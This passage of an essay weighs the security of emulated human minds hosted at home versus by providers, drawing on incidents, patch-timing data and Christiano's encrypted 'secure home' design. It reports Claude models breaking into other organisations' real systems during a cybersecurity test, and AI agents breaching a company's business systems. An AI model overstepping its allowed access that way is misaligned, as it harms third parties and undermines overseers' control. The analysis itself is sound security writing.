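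A household that installs updates promptly and uses good passwords might manage level 1 and perhaps level 2, but it could not afford the staff for level 4. The level a mind needs depends on who wants it. The program that spread Mirai was hardly more than a level 1 threat to any particular household, while the spies who stole Microsoft's signing key belonged at level 4 or above.

In May 2025 Anthropic introduced more than 100 security controls for its most capable model at the time. They were meant to stop most attackers, including criminal groups, but the company did not promise that they would stop sophisticated insiders or a state that singled it out. This protection corresponds roughly to level 3 on RAND's scale. Laboratories publish few details of their defences, because the details would also help attackers, so outsiders in late 2026 have difficulty placing any laboratory on the scale.

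One of Anthropic's controls limits how quickly data can leave the computers that hold the weights. Such a limit would protect a mind even better, if minds are as large as rough estimates suggest. Over a one-gigabit-per-second connection, a thief could copy a one-terabyte model in a little over two hours, but a 1.3-petabyte mind would take about four months. An ordinary home connection would give a self-hosted mind some of this protection, provided someone noticed the traffic. A slow connection would not help if a burglar carried off the disks, or if the parts that made the mind a particular person could fit in a much smaller file.

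### Cathedral's way into Anthropic

In October 2026 the security startup Cathedral reported that its AI agents had found a way into Anthropic's internal systems in less than 12 hours. Crónica Viva's *agentes de IA de la startup Cathedral acceden a los sistemas internos* (2026) summarises Cathedral's report and Anthropic's reply, which both appeared in The Washington Post. The agents exploited flaws in other companies' software that Anthropic used for administration and sales. They reached meeting transcripts, salaries, job offers and messages between staff.

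Anthropic confirmed that Cathedral had reached a limited amount of information in its sales, personnel and IT systems, but said the intruders had not reached its source code, model weights or users' conversations with Claude, its AI model. Anthropic had noticed some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, shut off access the same day, and found no sign that anyone else had used the flaws.

The two companies disagree about how dangerous the intrusion was and whether it was legitimate. Anthropic accused Cathedral of exaggerating the threat to national security and of breaking the rules of its program for paying researchers who report flaws. Cathedral replied that it had followed the standards for security research (Abdullahi, 2026, *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems in 12 Hours, Report Says*). Each has an interest in its own account, since Cathedral sells security and Anthropic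 needs its customers' trust. *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours* (Tangermann, 2026) points out that former members of DOGE, the US government's cost-cutting office, founded Cathedral.

If Anthropic's account is right, the separation between its office software and its models held. But Cathedral's agents stopped after less than a day, so the episode doesn't show how far a patient thief would have got. At GoDaddy, an intruder seems to have moved from one service into another because the company had linked them. The thieves at Binance began with one engineer, and a patient thief could use salaries and private messages to work out which engineers guard the weights, which are unhappy, and how to write to them convincingly.

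Alex Stamos, the head of security at the AI company Cognition, told the newspaper that connecting outside programs to company systems is a huge problem for everyone. A provider of hosted minds would also need software for billing, hiring and customer support. A household would need hardly any of it, which is a real advantage of self-hosting because attackers can't break in through software that isn't installed.

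### The recording device at OpenAI

On 30 September 2026 OpenAI's staff found a small audio recorder behind a television in a conference room used by executives. ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026) reports that the room had no camera when someone hid the recorder there. OpenAI used its own AI models to examine the recorder and work out where it had come from, and then installed a camera. According to the FBI, the camera filmed an engineer checking behind the television. The FBI arrested him on 9 October, and OpenAI dismissed him.

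The engineer has pleaded not guilty to one charge of secretly recording private conversations and faces up to five years in prison if convicted. Constantin (2026), in *Ex-OpenAI engineer in bugging case faces January trial*, gives the trial date as 20 January 2027. Prosecutors have described frequent contact between the engineer, a Saudi citizen, and a member of the Saudi royal family, but they have not charged him with espionage. Deccan Chronicle's *US Judge Orders Release of Saudi Engineer in OpenAI Case* (2026) reports that a judge granted him bail on 24 November, saying "there is no spy story that we are talking about right now". The Jerusalem Post's *Saudi ex-OpenAI engineer granted bail in alleged spying case* adds that he must wear an ankle monitor and stay in northern California.

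OpenAI said it had no indication that he had improperly accessed its weights, source code or customers' data. Whoever hid the recorder didn't need a flaw in the company's software, so a patch couldn't have kept it out. Executives might mention in a meeting who holds which keys, or which defence isn't working yet.

The company found the recorder within days and had the cameras, staff and AI models to investigate. Most people would not think to look behind their television, though they let far fewer people into their homes.

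### Faster attacks

In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that had found thousands of serious flaws in every major operating system and web browser. *Anthropic Is Warning About Future Cyber Risks* (Konrad, 2026) reports that the company held the model back from general release because of what attackers might do with it. Operating systems and browsers are among the most carefully examined programs in the world, so the discovery suggests that less popular software has plenty of flaws too. That would probably include software for running a mind, at least at first.

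Finding a flaw before attackers do gives defenders a chance to fix it, but someone still has to write the patch. *Security flaws in Anthropic tech 'exposed by ethical hackers'* (Matthews, 2026) describes a case from November in which researchers at Alt Security found dozens of flaws in software built on the Model Context Protocol, a standard that lets AI assistants work with other computer systems. Developers had fixed the five flaws that Alt Security had made public, but many of those it had reported privately were still unpatched.

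Attackers have been getting faster at exploiting software flaws for years, since before AI could help them much. Mandiant, a security company owned by Google, found that the average time between the release of a patch and the first known attack on the flaw fell from 63 days in 2018 and 2019 to 32 days in 2021 and 2022, and to five days in 2023. VulnCheck found that 32% of the flaws it added to its list of exploited flaws in the first half of 2025 had been attacked by the day they became public.

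These figures cover only flaws that attackers are known to have used, and attackers never use most flaws. Researchers have also become better at spotting the first attacks, which makes the gap look shorter. Even so, a difference of 58 days is too large for better detection alone to explain.

The change matters most to people who install updates on a schedule. Suppose an owner updates a machine every 30 days, and a patch is equally likely to come out on any day in between. The owner would install every patch in time if attacks began 63 days after its release, but would be late for five patches out of six if attacks began after five days. Updating daily would solve this, though it would not stop zero-day attacks.

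The first step of an attack, finding vulnerable machines, can now take only hours. Constantin (2026), in *A Chinese state-linked botnet has grown to 1,500 hacked routers*, reports on a botnet called JDY, which Black Lotus Labs links to hackers working for the Chinese state. It has more than doubled from 650 devices, most of them in the United States. It uses routers in homes and small offices to search for machines with newly announced flaws, and passes what it finds to other hackers. Attackers may therefore already have a list of targets when they work out how to use a flaw. Owners may still have more than a few hours before an attack, because breaking into a machine is a separate step from finding it.

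AI can also help a criminal sort through the results of a break-in. The DFIR Report (2026) describes an attacker who used it to collect stolen logins more efficiently and decide which victims were worth more attention. The people behind Mirai and DeadBolt, by contrast, treated nearly every device alike. An AI program that reads stolen data would probably recognise a self-hosted mind, which makes the mind less likely to go unnoticed among millions of ordinary machines.

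### Faster patches, and who gets them

Machines can also write patches. In August 2025 DARPA, a US defence research agency, held the final of a contest for AI systems that find and repair flaws without human help. The organisers had planted flaws in widely used programs, and the competing systems found 54 of them and patched 43, at an average cost of about $152 per task. Today's models are much more capable, so the cost of writing a patch should no longer be a good reason for a manufacturer to leave a flaw open, though testing the patch on real equipment still takes time.

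Large defenders have had the best tools first. CX Today's *The Next CX Security Risk May Be the AI Agent* reports that OpenAI was giving its strongest security models to organisations that protect critical infrastructure and digital services. In November 2026 Anthropic released its newest model in two versions, described in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*. Anyone can use Claude Fable 5.2, which has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity, but organisations have to apply for Claude Mythos 5.2. A provider of hosted minds would have a good chance of getting access to such a model, and could use it to examine its own software, write a patch and install the patch on every machine the same day.

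Households would get part of the benefit indirectly, because when a large company repairs Linux or a browser, everyone who installs the update is safer. But if AI uncovers thousands of flaws, there will be many more updates to install. Owners who keep up with them could end up better protected than before, while those who don't could fall further behind.

The strongest reason for optimism about self-hosting is that an AI agent could maintain the computer's security for the owner. Most private users in the Nextcloud survey ran their server alone. An agent could check security announcements every hour, test a patch on a spare machine, install it overnight and reverse it if something broke. It could also look after the computer while the mind was switched off for a restart. Until recently, only organisations that paid people to work in shifts had similar round-the-clock maintenance.

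It is too early to know how reliable such an administrator would be over many years. It would need complete control of the machine, which would make it an insider. CX Today reports that Anthropic found four incidents in which Claude models broke into other organisations' real systems while taking a cybersecurity test. Anthropic found the first three by searching roughly 141,000 transcripts, so they were rare, and the models had been asked to attack something. An agent told to install updates has much less reason to go wrong in that way. But if it did overstep on a mind's machine, it could make an alteration that nobody had asked for.

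Many agents also send their requests to a model that runs at a large company. An owner who moved a mind home to avoid a provider would give another provider a way in by using one of these agents. A freely available model running on the owner's hardware would avoid this, but it would be somewhat less capable, and the owner would have to keep its software updated too. If thousands of households chose the same agent, they would all share any flaw in it, as with the passwords on Dahua's cameras.

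Providers therefore gain first, but private owners may gain more in the end because they start with much less help. AI does almost nothing to protect devices that their manufacturers no longer support. Attackers can use AI to search an old router's firmware for flaws without the manufacturer's cooperation. The owner's AI might find the same flaw and write a fix, but a router that accepts only firmware signed by its manufacturer would not install it. In that case, an AI administrator could at best notice that support has ended and tell the owner to buy a new router.

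## Arguments and designs for protecting emulated minds

Most writers on emulated minds treat computer security as one assumption in a larger argument about economics or war. Some assume that owners will manage to protect such minds, and others doubt it. The computer scientist Paul Christiano has sketched a way to encrypt a mind so that even the computer's owner could not read or alter it.

### Hanson's economy and the fear of theft

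In *The Age of Em*, Hanson (2016) imagines an economy in which emulated minds do nearly all the work. An employer trains one mind for a job and copies it as often as necessary, and most copies exist only to finish a short task. A few minds let anyone copy and run them, but most fear mind theft, because a thief could torture or enslave the copy, learn its secrets, or profit from training that somebody else paid for.

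Stealing an ordinary emulated worker might bring little profit. Hanson expects competition to push wages down to within about a factor of four of the cost of renting the computer, and argues that such low wages would leave little to gain from owning slaves. That would discourage a thief who wanted cheap labour and had to pay for hardware, but not a spy who wanted one person's secrets or a thief who also stole the computing time.

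In this scenario, a typical mind runs a thousand times faster than a human brain. A thief with similar hardware could question a stolen copy for nearly three years of its own time in a single day. Speed would also help a mind that looked after its own machine. In 2023, attackers needed five days on average to exploit a newly patched flaw, which would feel like almost 14 years to such a mind. But it would lose three and a half days of its own time to a five-minute restart.

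In Hanson's scenario, most emulated minds would live in a few dense cities on rented hardware with shared cooling, so they would in effect be a provider's customers. Two minds running at a thousand times human speed would have to be within about 15 kilometres of each other to talk without noticeable delays. A fast mind on a computer in a remote house could exchange letters with the city but could hardly hold a conversation with anyone there.

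### Caplan's objection

Hanson believes there would be many ways to avoid mind theft. In explaining why cities of emulated minds could grow so large, he writes that "well-designed computers can be secure from theft, assault, and disease". In a blog post, *Hanson's Predictions*, the economist Bryan Caplan accepts this claim for theft, assault and disease in the ordinary human sense, but asks why computer viruses couldn't plague emulated minds as germs plague people.

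Hanson's claim is hard to refute because it covers only well-designed computers. GoDaddy's servers and most home routers would not have qualified. He also lists "more difficult computer security" among the variations on his main scenario, so he assumes good security for the sake of the forecast. On present evidence, Caplan has the stronger argument.

The comparison with germs is imperfect, though. Unlike a germ, an attacker can choose a particular victim and steal a copy of the mind. An infected mind could also be restored from a clean backup, which a sick body can't be. Another difference comes from Hanson's own forecast that most wages would go to about a thousand "clans", each made up of copies of one person. Copies would share habits and blind spots, so a trick that fooled one would probably fool many others.

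### Stolen computers and the risk of war

Eckersley and Sandberg expect emulation to be more dangerous to world politics if computing time is easy to steal.

An emulated mind could gain power by copying itself onto every computer it could get, and the copies would share its goals. Peter Eckersley, then chief computer scientist at the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, made this argument in *A conversation with Peter Eckersley, May 27, 2015* (2015), an interview with the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. A billionaire today who wants to achieve more has to find other people and lead them well, he said, whereas a thousand times the computing power could give an emulated mind a thousand times the capacity to act.

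A group of emulated minds that had to buy or rent computers could grow only as fast as its income allowed, while a group that could steal computers could grow as fast as it could break into them. Each theft would weaken someone else, and would stop any other mind running on the stolen computer.

Eckersley also expected rival groups of emulated minds to have reasons to attack first, and thought such attacks might escalate in unexpected ways. Easy theft would make waiting more dangerous, because a group that waited might lose the computers it needed to defend itself. Secure computers would therefore remove much of the pressure to attack first, but not every danger Eckersley mentioned. People with dangerous personalities might still gain power through emulation, and competition might favour minds that were aggressive or did nothing but work.

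The step about stealing computers is weaker than it looks, because the machines that are easiest to take over today could not run a mind. If each of the 1.3 million devices in the XCPE botnet had two gigabytes of memory, together they would have 2.6 petabytes, enough in theory for one or two human minds at a rough estimate of 1.3 to 2.6 petabytes each. But the parts of a brain constantly exchange signals, and home internet connections are much too slow to carry them. Thieves would need data centres or home machines built to run minds, so a household that hosted a mind would own one of the few home computers worth stealing for this purpose.

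One of the paper's scenarios is called "The Attacker Always Wins", according to *Link; Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?*, a discussion on the forum of the science fiction project Orion's Arm. The person who started the discussion thought emulated minds could be in even more danger if AI came first, because a highly capable AI would find it fairly easy to hack or enslave them. AI is now far ahead of emulation, but it helps defenders as well as attackers, so its lead doesn't settle which side will win.

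### Whether to hurry, and whether to publish

Eckersley and Sandberg think emulation would be safer if it arrived sooner, because the first minds would run on slower processors and have more gradual effects. Processors have improved a good deal since they wrote in 2014, so some of that benefit is gone. They also suggest, less confidently, that scanning brains before neuroscience fully understands them may be safer, because more minds could then start at about the same time.

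If brains are scanned early, the scans would sit in storage for years before anyone could run them, and a thief could take one and wait for the software. Hanson recommends speeding up work on models of brain cells for a different reason. He expects the transition to emulations to take people by surprise if those models are the last part to be developed.

Whether to publish the methods and code also depends on security. According to Eckersley and Sandberg, openness makes emulation safer if people can keep the computers secure, but may make it more dangerous if insecurity is "deep and unavoidable". They cite arguments that the computers can be secured, and tentatively recommend open research and free software. Eckersley said in his interview that private AI development at large companies could concentrate power in a few hands, a reason for openness that would apply to emulation as well.

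Publishing the software that runs emulated minds would make self-hosting possible, but it would also let thieves run stolen minds. Most people would gain from publication if theft were rare. If theft were common, keeping the software secret might slow thieves down, but it would not stop anyone who broke into a working machine, which would hold both the mind and the program.

Eckersley's view of existing machines was less optimistic than the paper's view of computers in general. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Dr. Peter Eckersley, August 4, 2015* (2015), he said researchers disagreed over whether anyone could build a truly secure system with current hardware, and he thought they would have to start from scratch. One reason was timing attacks, like the later one on Google's cloud. Attackers can also learn secrets from a machine's power use or radio signals. Computers also contain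 smaller computers whose designs date from the 1980s and 1990s.

These views are compatible, since a problem can be solvable even if no one has solved it. Eckersley worried that AI researchers had more incentive to be first than to be secure. A company trying to run the first emulated mind would probably have the same incentive.

He also thought it technically feasible to build computers that keep data encrypted at every stage, though nobody did so in practice in 2015. Cloud companies encrypted data on its way to them but decrypted it for processing, because this let them redesign their services without redoing the encryption. Christiano's proposal would keep a mind encrypted even while it was thinking.

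### A home that its host cannot open

Christiano's essay *Secure homes for digital people* begins with the fear that whoever controls the hardware could take a mind's code and run many copies of it in horrible conditions. He wants the mind to control its own surroundings and sensations, and he wants to prevent anyone from copying it or returning it to an earlier state without its permission.

The first step is to write a simple program called the home, a comfortable virtual place that the mind controls. When someone sends a message, the mind decides whether and how to hear it. It can visit a virtual world on another person's server, set limits on what it experiences there, and quickly retreat to the home. It can pause itself for as long as it likes, or permanently. It also has private storage and can check the digital signatures on messages to confirm who sent them.

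The second step is to apply indistinguishability obfuscation to the mind and the home together. Obfuscation rewrites a program to hide its workings without changing its results. Indistinguishability obfuscation guarantees only that if two programs of the same size always produce the same outputs, nobody can feasibly tell which of them an obfuscated version came from. Cryptographers have found that this is enough to hide a secret key inside a suitably built program.

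Lastly, someone has to destroy every unprotected copy of the mind. A forgotten scan or old backup would let a thief bypass the encryption.

### One step of the controller

Obfuscation applies to a fixed calculation that takes an input, gives a result and ends, whereas a mind keeps running. Christiano therefore divides the mind's life into steps. If S[t] is the state of the mind and home at step t, and C is the calculation that moves them forward, then

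(S[t+1], output[t]) = C(S[t], input[t])

The input might be a friend's message and the output the mind's reply. The host (whoever runs the computer) has only S′[t], an encrypted and signed version of S[t], and an obfuscated program called the controller, which contains a hidden secret key. The host never sees S[t] itself. At each step, it gives the controller S′[t] and the new input, and the controller does five things.

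| Operation | What happens | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Verify | The controller checks the signature on S′[t] | It rejects any state that the host has altered |
| Decrypt | It recovers S[t] with the hidden key | The readable state exists only inside the obfuscated program |
| Compute | It applies C to S[t] and the input | The mind lives through this step and may reply |
| Encrypt | It encrypts the new state, S[t+1] | The host can store the state but not read it |
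| Sign | It signs the encrypted state, giving S′[t+1] | It will accept this state at the next step |

The host stores S′[t+1] and delivers the reply. An engineer who copied the provider's disks would get an unreadable file, and changing one digit of it would invalidate its signature. This would have defeated the kind of alteration GoDaddy's intruder could have made.

But the engineer could still run the file. Anyone with the controller and an encrypted state can continue the mind's life, so a host could start several copies. It could also restore an old state, because the signature proves that the controller produced the state but not that it is the latest one.

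Rewinding a mind to an earlier state is a powerful attack. The host could save the mind just before asking it for a password, try a billion approaches, and restore the saved state after every refusal. The mind would remember none of the failed attempts, and the host would need only one success. A rewound mind might also have told outsiders things it no longer remembers revealing.

### Keeping to a single timeline

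To prevent rewinding, Christiano adds a small tamper-resistant device with its own secret key and a counter. The host must send each input to the device before sending it to the mind. The device signs the input together with the current count, then increases the count by one. The controller proceeds only if the signature is valid and the count matches the mind's current step.

Suppose the count has reached 500. The device signs one message with that number, then moves on to 501 and never signs another message with 500. If the host later restores the mind to its state at step 500, it can give the mind only the same message, which will produce the same reply. The host learns nothing new, though the mind may have lived through the moment twice.

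The mind can still agree to be copied. To do so, it needs the public key of a second device, and the manufacturer's signature on that key shows that the device is genuine. A trusted company could do the device's job remotely, but every new input would have to travel to the company and back.

Relying on a single counter would also be risky, because if it broke, nobody could give the mind a new experience again, however many backups existed. The bitcoin owners' method of requiring two of three keys could be adapted here. The mind would have three counters and accept an input only if two of them had signed it. Two different inputs for the same step would need four signatures, so at least one counter would have to sign both, which it would be built not to do. The mind could therefore lose one counter and keep running without making rewinding possible.

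Repeating old steps could even improve backups. After a disk failure, the host could load last week's encrypted state and feed it the signed messages received since then. The mind would catch up to the present with no gap in its memory, provided the host had kept the messages somewhere safe.

All of this depends on the devices being secure. Eckersley's warning about timing and power use applies to them, and a dishonest manufacturer could keep a copy of each key. Someone with the keys could rewind the mind but could not read its state.

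Christiano also describes a version with simpler devices, each holding two secrets and revealing only one. At each step, the controller converts the input and the serial numbers of the next hundred devices into a string of a hundred ones and zeros. Each digit determines which secret one device must reveal. A different input would give a different string, so running the mind on both inputs would require some device to reveal both its secrets.

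Each device works only once, so a mind that took in new information every second would use up 8.6 million a day. To use fewer, it would have to collect its messages and read them in batches. A string of a hundred digits is also probably too short. If the rule for making the string is public, an attacker who tried about a million billion inputs could expect to find two with the same string, and large computers can already try that many. A longer string would solve this problem but use even more devices.

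A third version would use a small quantum computer holding a secret that the laws of physics prevent anyone from copying. Before each step, the controller would make the quantum computer change the secret irreversibly and prove that it had done so. This would probably remove the need for a trusted manufacturer. Christiano gives the idea at least an 85% chance of working but says it needs new research. The design protects a mind only once the secret exists, so someone with an earlier copy might set up a secret for each duplicate. It would also fail against an attacker whose quantum computer was large enough to run the whole home.

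### What the protection would cost

Obfuscating the whole mind with existing methods would be impractically slow. Christiano estimates that the slowdown would be closer to a factor of ten billion than a factor of ten. He therefore suggests obfuscating only the controller and finding a faster way to protect the brain simulation, which accounts for most of the computation.

One candidate is homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer calculate with data without decrypting it. Christiano guesses that this might eventually slow the mind by a factor of 100 to 1,000. Alternatively, the host could do the calculation and prove to the controller that the answer is correct, which he thinks could slow the mind by a factor closer to 2 than to 100. The proof would stop the host from altering the mind but not from reading it, so the data would need separate protection. Protecting the data might take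 less computation for a brain than for most programs, because only the brain's state has to be hidden, not the fact that the host is simulating a brain.

He would not be surprised if all this brought the slowdown to a factor of two, but finds 10 or 10,000 plausible too.

| Slowdown | Time needed to live through one day on the same hardware |
|---|---|
| 2 | 2 days |
| 10 | 10 days |
| 10,000 | 27 years |
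| 10 billion | 27 million years |

These are an expert's guesses about cryptography that nobody has built, and the range is too wide to plan around. At the lower end, a mind could offset the slowdown by paying for more or faster hardware. In Hanson's economy, a worker who earned four times the cost of its hardware could afford to double that cost but not to multiply it by ten. Employers might also prefer an unprotected copy that did the same work at half the price.

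Christiano expects the protection to remain too expensive for most digital people, and hopes they will be able to feel secure for other reasons. The minds that most need it may be unable to get it, because someone who creates a mind to exploit it has no reason to pay for encryption that would keep them out.

### What encryption would not prevent

The home is software, so it could have vulnerabilities. An attacker could send it trillions of malicious messages to find one that makes it leak the mind's code. Christiano thinks this problem would be fatal given modern software engineering unless the home were extremely simple, but he expects that writing a secure home will eventually be easier than making the cryptography fast enough.

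Patching the home would be awkward because the design keeps outsiders from changing anything inside it, including a provider's engineers with an urgent repair. Even on a provider's computer, the mind would have to decide whether a patch was genuine and install it itself. If it was careless about updates, nobody could force a patch onto its home, as QNAP did with its customers' storage boxes.

An attacker could also persuade the mind to hand over its code. The home could make this harder by denying the mind access to its own code, but then the mind could not check itself for changes made before the encryption. Christiano doubts that such limits would hold against enough persuasion, especially if the attacker could rewind the mind and try again.

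The counter would stop the attacker from practising on the mind itself, but someone who had collected years of the mind's messages could train an AI model on them and test arguments on the model until one worked. Even a poor imitation might predict which stories the person would fall for.

The minds Hanson describes know that others sometimes place them in simulations they can't tell from reality, so when something unusual happens, they suspect a test and behave with special care. A mind that treated every strange request this way would be harder to trick, though it might also ignore a friend with a real emergency. The home could also delay any request to copy the mind or release its code. In the August interview with Open Philanthropy, Eckersley suggested that researchers should teach AI systems to notice when something familiar is slightly wrong, such as a human face under duress. A system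 trained this way could warn the mind or a trusted friend during the delay.

Encryption can't force a host to run a program. The host could switch the mind off, slow it down, give it too little memory or hold back its messages. The home could pause the mind when resources ran short, so that it didn't suffer from the shortage, but somebody else would have to start it again.

### What the design does to the choice of host

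If the design worked at a reasonable price, it would remove the main objection to using a provider. A bribed engineer or a spy with a stolen signing key would get only an unreadable file and could not run the mind on new inputs without its counters. *Practitioner forecasts of technological progress in biostasis* notes that people who believe the emulation would really be them may worry more about someone else controlling the operating system. Those people would benefit most, since whoever controlled the operating system could no longer look inside the emulation.

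The design would also limit what a government could learn through a provider. In the May interview with Open Philanthropy, Eckersley described an American legal doctrine that lets police search papers without a warrant if their owner has handed them to another party, such as a bank. Courts had not settled whether it covered data in the cloud. He also described letters the FBI can use to demand information from a company and forbid it to tell anyone. A provider that held only an encrypted mind could not reveal the mind's thoughts, but it could still obey an order to switch the mind off.

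Self-hosted minds would also benefit, because a burglar who took the computer could not read what was on it. But the counters would have to be kept somewhere else. If they were inside the stolen machine, the burglar could continue the mind's only timeline, while the family's backup could only repeat the past. With three counters, the owner could spread them out like a bitcoin owner's keys, so that nobody who held just one could run the mind on anything new.

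Once the host can't read or alter the mind, the main concerns are keeping the machine running and paying for the extra hardware. A large provider can do both more easily. If the protection made the mind run ten times slower, someone self-hosting would need room and electricity at home for ten times as much equipment to make up the lost speed. A hosted mind could also leave encrypted backups with several rival companies without trusting any of them with its contents. Self-hosting would still appeal to anyone who feared that a company would switch them off or censor their messages.

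Whether a mind is self-hosted or run by a provider, it would be exposed while the brain is scanned and the result encrypted, because the computer doing this must handle the mind in readable form. A dishonest scanning company could keep a copy, and encrypting the original later would not protect that copy. Customers could insist on encrypting the scan on their own offline computer, but the company's scanner would still have recorded the data unencrypted first.

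## What the cases share and how far they apply to a mind

The table compares the main cases by how often intruders got in, how soon a patch arrived, how much a single flaw or secret exposed, and whether victims could undo the loss.

| Case | Share broken into | Time to a patch | What one flaw or secret exposed | Could victims undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mirai's cameras and recorders | Unknown; about 600,000 devices at the peak | The original attack needed no flaw | Every reachable unit with the same factory password | Yes, with a restart and a new password |
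| Home routers | Unknown | From days to never | All models with the same code, or all routers that one company manages | Yes, by replacing the router |
| QNAP storage boxes | About 4% in the first wave, perhaps one in seven in the largest | Days, when QNAP forced the update | Every vulnerable box on the internet | Only with a separate backup |
| Customers' own Exchange servers | 2% to 17% around the patch's release | A week for most, years for some | Every unpatched server on the internet | Not the theft of mail |
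| Hosting and cloud companies | Unknown | Three days for every customer in one good case | Up to nearly every customer | Rarely |
| Owners of cryptocurrency | Unknown; at least 80,000 victims in 2025 | Depends on the owner | Usually one owner's coins | Almost never |
| Cryptocurrency exchanges | Unknown; the $6.34 billion theft of October 2026 took roughly 3.9% of what Binance held for its customers | Depends on the exchange | Many customers' coins | Yes, if the exchange can pay |
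| OpenClaw agents | Unknown; one count found 35% open to takeover | Slow for many owners | Every agent with the same unpatched version | Unknown |

The only figures for the share of machines broken into come from the worst weeks of attacks on QNAP devices and Exchange servers. There is no comparable figure for machines run by a provider, so the cases can't show which arrangement is broken into more often. They show that a good provider patches faster than most owners, and that shared failures are common in homes as well as at providers.

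Homes and providers tend to make different mistakes. *Homogeneous Enclave Software Vs Controlled Heterogeneous Enclave Software* (Schneider 2008) is Fred Schneider and Ken Birman's report on a workshop about a US Air Force plan to put the same software on all its desktop computers. It divides attacks into three kinds. Configuration attacks exploit the way someone set up a machine, technology attacks exploit a flaw in its software, and trust attacks exploit a wrong assumption about which other machines are safe.

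Most of the home cases involved either poor configuration, such as factory passwords and unprotected control pages, or missing patches, which leave known software flaws open to attack. Many of the worst breaches at companies involved misplaced trust. Microsoft's business mail servers accepted tokens signed with a consumer key, CloudNordic connected infected servers to its internal network, and Bybit's executives relied on another company's web page. A household with one machine has fewer such connections to secure.

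### A mind would bear its own losses

The owners of cameras infected by Mirai lost about $13.50 each and had little reason to act, but a mind that neglected its own machine would be risking itself. Motive matters, since infected customers were more likely to clean up their devices when their broadband company cut them off. A self-hosted mind would therefore probably be more careful than a camera owner, so Mirai probably makes self-hosting look worse than it would be.

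But people who store their files or bitcoin at home also bear their own losses, and they still lose a great deal. They are a better guide to a mind's behaviour than camera owners are. Even a motivated owner can't install a patch that the manufacturer hasn't written, and 181 router and camera models were still vulnerable with their newest firmware. If a relative or employer kept the machine, the mind would suffer from neglect that it could not prevent, much as Mirai's targets did.

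### Time, skill and copies

*CyberInsecurity* (Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues, 2003) warned that risk was growing mostly among ordinary consumers, because home computers were becoming more powerful while the average user was becoming less skilled. An emulated mind might escape this trend. If it ran fast, it would have more time to deal with each patch. It could also learn system administration or make a copy of itself to do the maintenance full time. This is probably the best reason to expect self-hosted minds to do better than today's households.

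But a provider could use the same methods. It could hire an emulated mind who was an excellent security engineer and run a copy for every rack of machines, while a household would have to rely on whoever lived there. Speed and copying would help self-hosted minds defend against outside attackers, but might not make them safer than hosted ones.

Copies also give thieves more targets. Dan Geer, the lead writer of the 2003 report, later published a simple formula for the risk to a group of machines. As Geer (2005), in *monoculture on the back of the envelope*, explains, if each of y machines has a chance x of infection, the chance that at least one becomes infected is

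1 − (1 − x)^y

Geer applied this to offices, where one infected computer can infect the rest. In an office with 5,000 computers, a risk of only 1 in 7,200 for each gives about a 50% chance of an infection. If a mind kept ten copies on separate machines, each with a 2% risk per year, there would be an 18% chance each year that an intruder got into at least one. The intruder would then have nearly all the memories of the other nine. Running the maintenance copy on the mind's own machine would avoid the extra targets, but a restart would then stop both.

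### A mind is worth a targeted attack

Herley (2016), in *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale*, asks why most internet users escape harm although they ignore most security advice. An attacker who tried everything would find any gap in a user's defences, but there are far too few attackers for every user to face one like that. With two billion people online, the paper's figure, even two million criminals would each have a thousand users to attack. Criminals who want money must also gain more from an average attack than it costs them.

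They therefore favour scalable attacks, whose cost hardly rises with the number of victims. If C(N) is the cost of attacking N people, an attack is scalable when C(2N) is much less than 2 × C(N). Spam and Mirai's scans are examples. An attack that requires work on each victim is not scalable, even if it is easy to carry out once. *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011), by Dinei Florêncio and Cormac Herley, gives the example of someone whose dog's name would help a thief open their bank account. Learning one dog's name might be profitable, but learning a million would cost far more than the information was worth.

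A mind could easily be valuable enough for an attacker to target individually. According to *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale*, an earlier paper by Herley, targeted attacks need victims whose value is both concentrated and visible. A few minds might be worth enormous sums to a thief, so their value would be concentrated. Its visibility would depend on where a mind was hosted, because everyone would know that a company hosting minds had them, while a mind at home might be hard to find.

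Rare targets are hard to find even with good clues. Suppose that one home in 100 runs a mind, and that 90% of homes with unusually high electricity use run one. If only one home in 100,000 ran a mind, the same clue would be right less than 1% of the time, so an attacker relying on it would need more than 100 attempts for each success. Herley suggests adding decoys to waste attackers' effort. Volunteers could run machines that looked from outside as though they held minds.

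AI weakens the protection that comes from being hard to find. In *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits*, Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2025) argue that criminals once had to choose between attacking many people cheaply and attacking a few thoroughly, but language models let them do both. A criminal can break into as many machines as possible and have a model read the contents of each one.

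The researchers tested this on half a million emails from about 150 employees of the bankrupt energy company Enron. A conventional search tool found just over 300 passwords, and about 30% of its results were wrong. A language model found over 600, with fewer than 5% wrong. Processing all the emails cost between $60 and $100, or less than a dollar per employee. At that price, a criminal would not need to know in advance which homes had minds in them.

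Carlini and colleagues also expect more attacks on programs that few people use. They calculate the value of an attack as the profit per victim times the number of victims, minus the cost of finding the flaw and developing the attack. Obscure programs used to be fairly safe because attacking their few users wouldn't recoup this cost, but AI lowers it. Emulation software would have few users at first, but the profit per victim could be high enough to attract criminals even if AI didn't make attacks cheaper. Language models have also become much better at finding flaws since the paper appeared in May 2025.

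Thieves would still have to make money from a stolen mind. They would need a very large computer to run it, and the mind might refuse to work. Herley stresses that turning access into money is much harder than it looks. That difficulty would discourage some ordinary thieves, but it would not stop spies, stalkers or others who are not after money, whom his argument does not cover.

On balance, the risk of a targeted attack counts against self-hosting for diplomats, famous people and anyone else with a determined enemy. An obscure person might be safer self-hosting, as long as attackers could not find the machine.

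### Nobody could repay a stolen mind

Bybit could replace its customers' stolen coins, but no provider, however rich, could make up for a stolen mind. The exchanges' record of repaying customers therefore makes managed hosting look more attractive than it should.

The lack of repayment also makes theft more profitable. Herley points out that banks can reverse most transfers once they discover fraud. Thieves therefore need accomplices to accept the stolen money and quickly send it on in a way the bank can't reverse, and a shortage of accomplices limits how much they can steal. A thief who copied a mind would not have this problem, because nobody could take the copy back remotely.

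The strongest argument for providers is that having to pay compensation can prevent thefts, even if the payment cannot undo them. A company that owed millions for every stolen mind would have good reason to spend more on security, and its insurer might demand inspections. A self-hosted mind already has the strongest possible reason to avoid theft, but it has less money to spend on prevention.

### A provider could be the attacker

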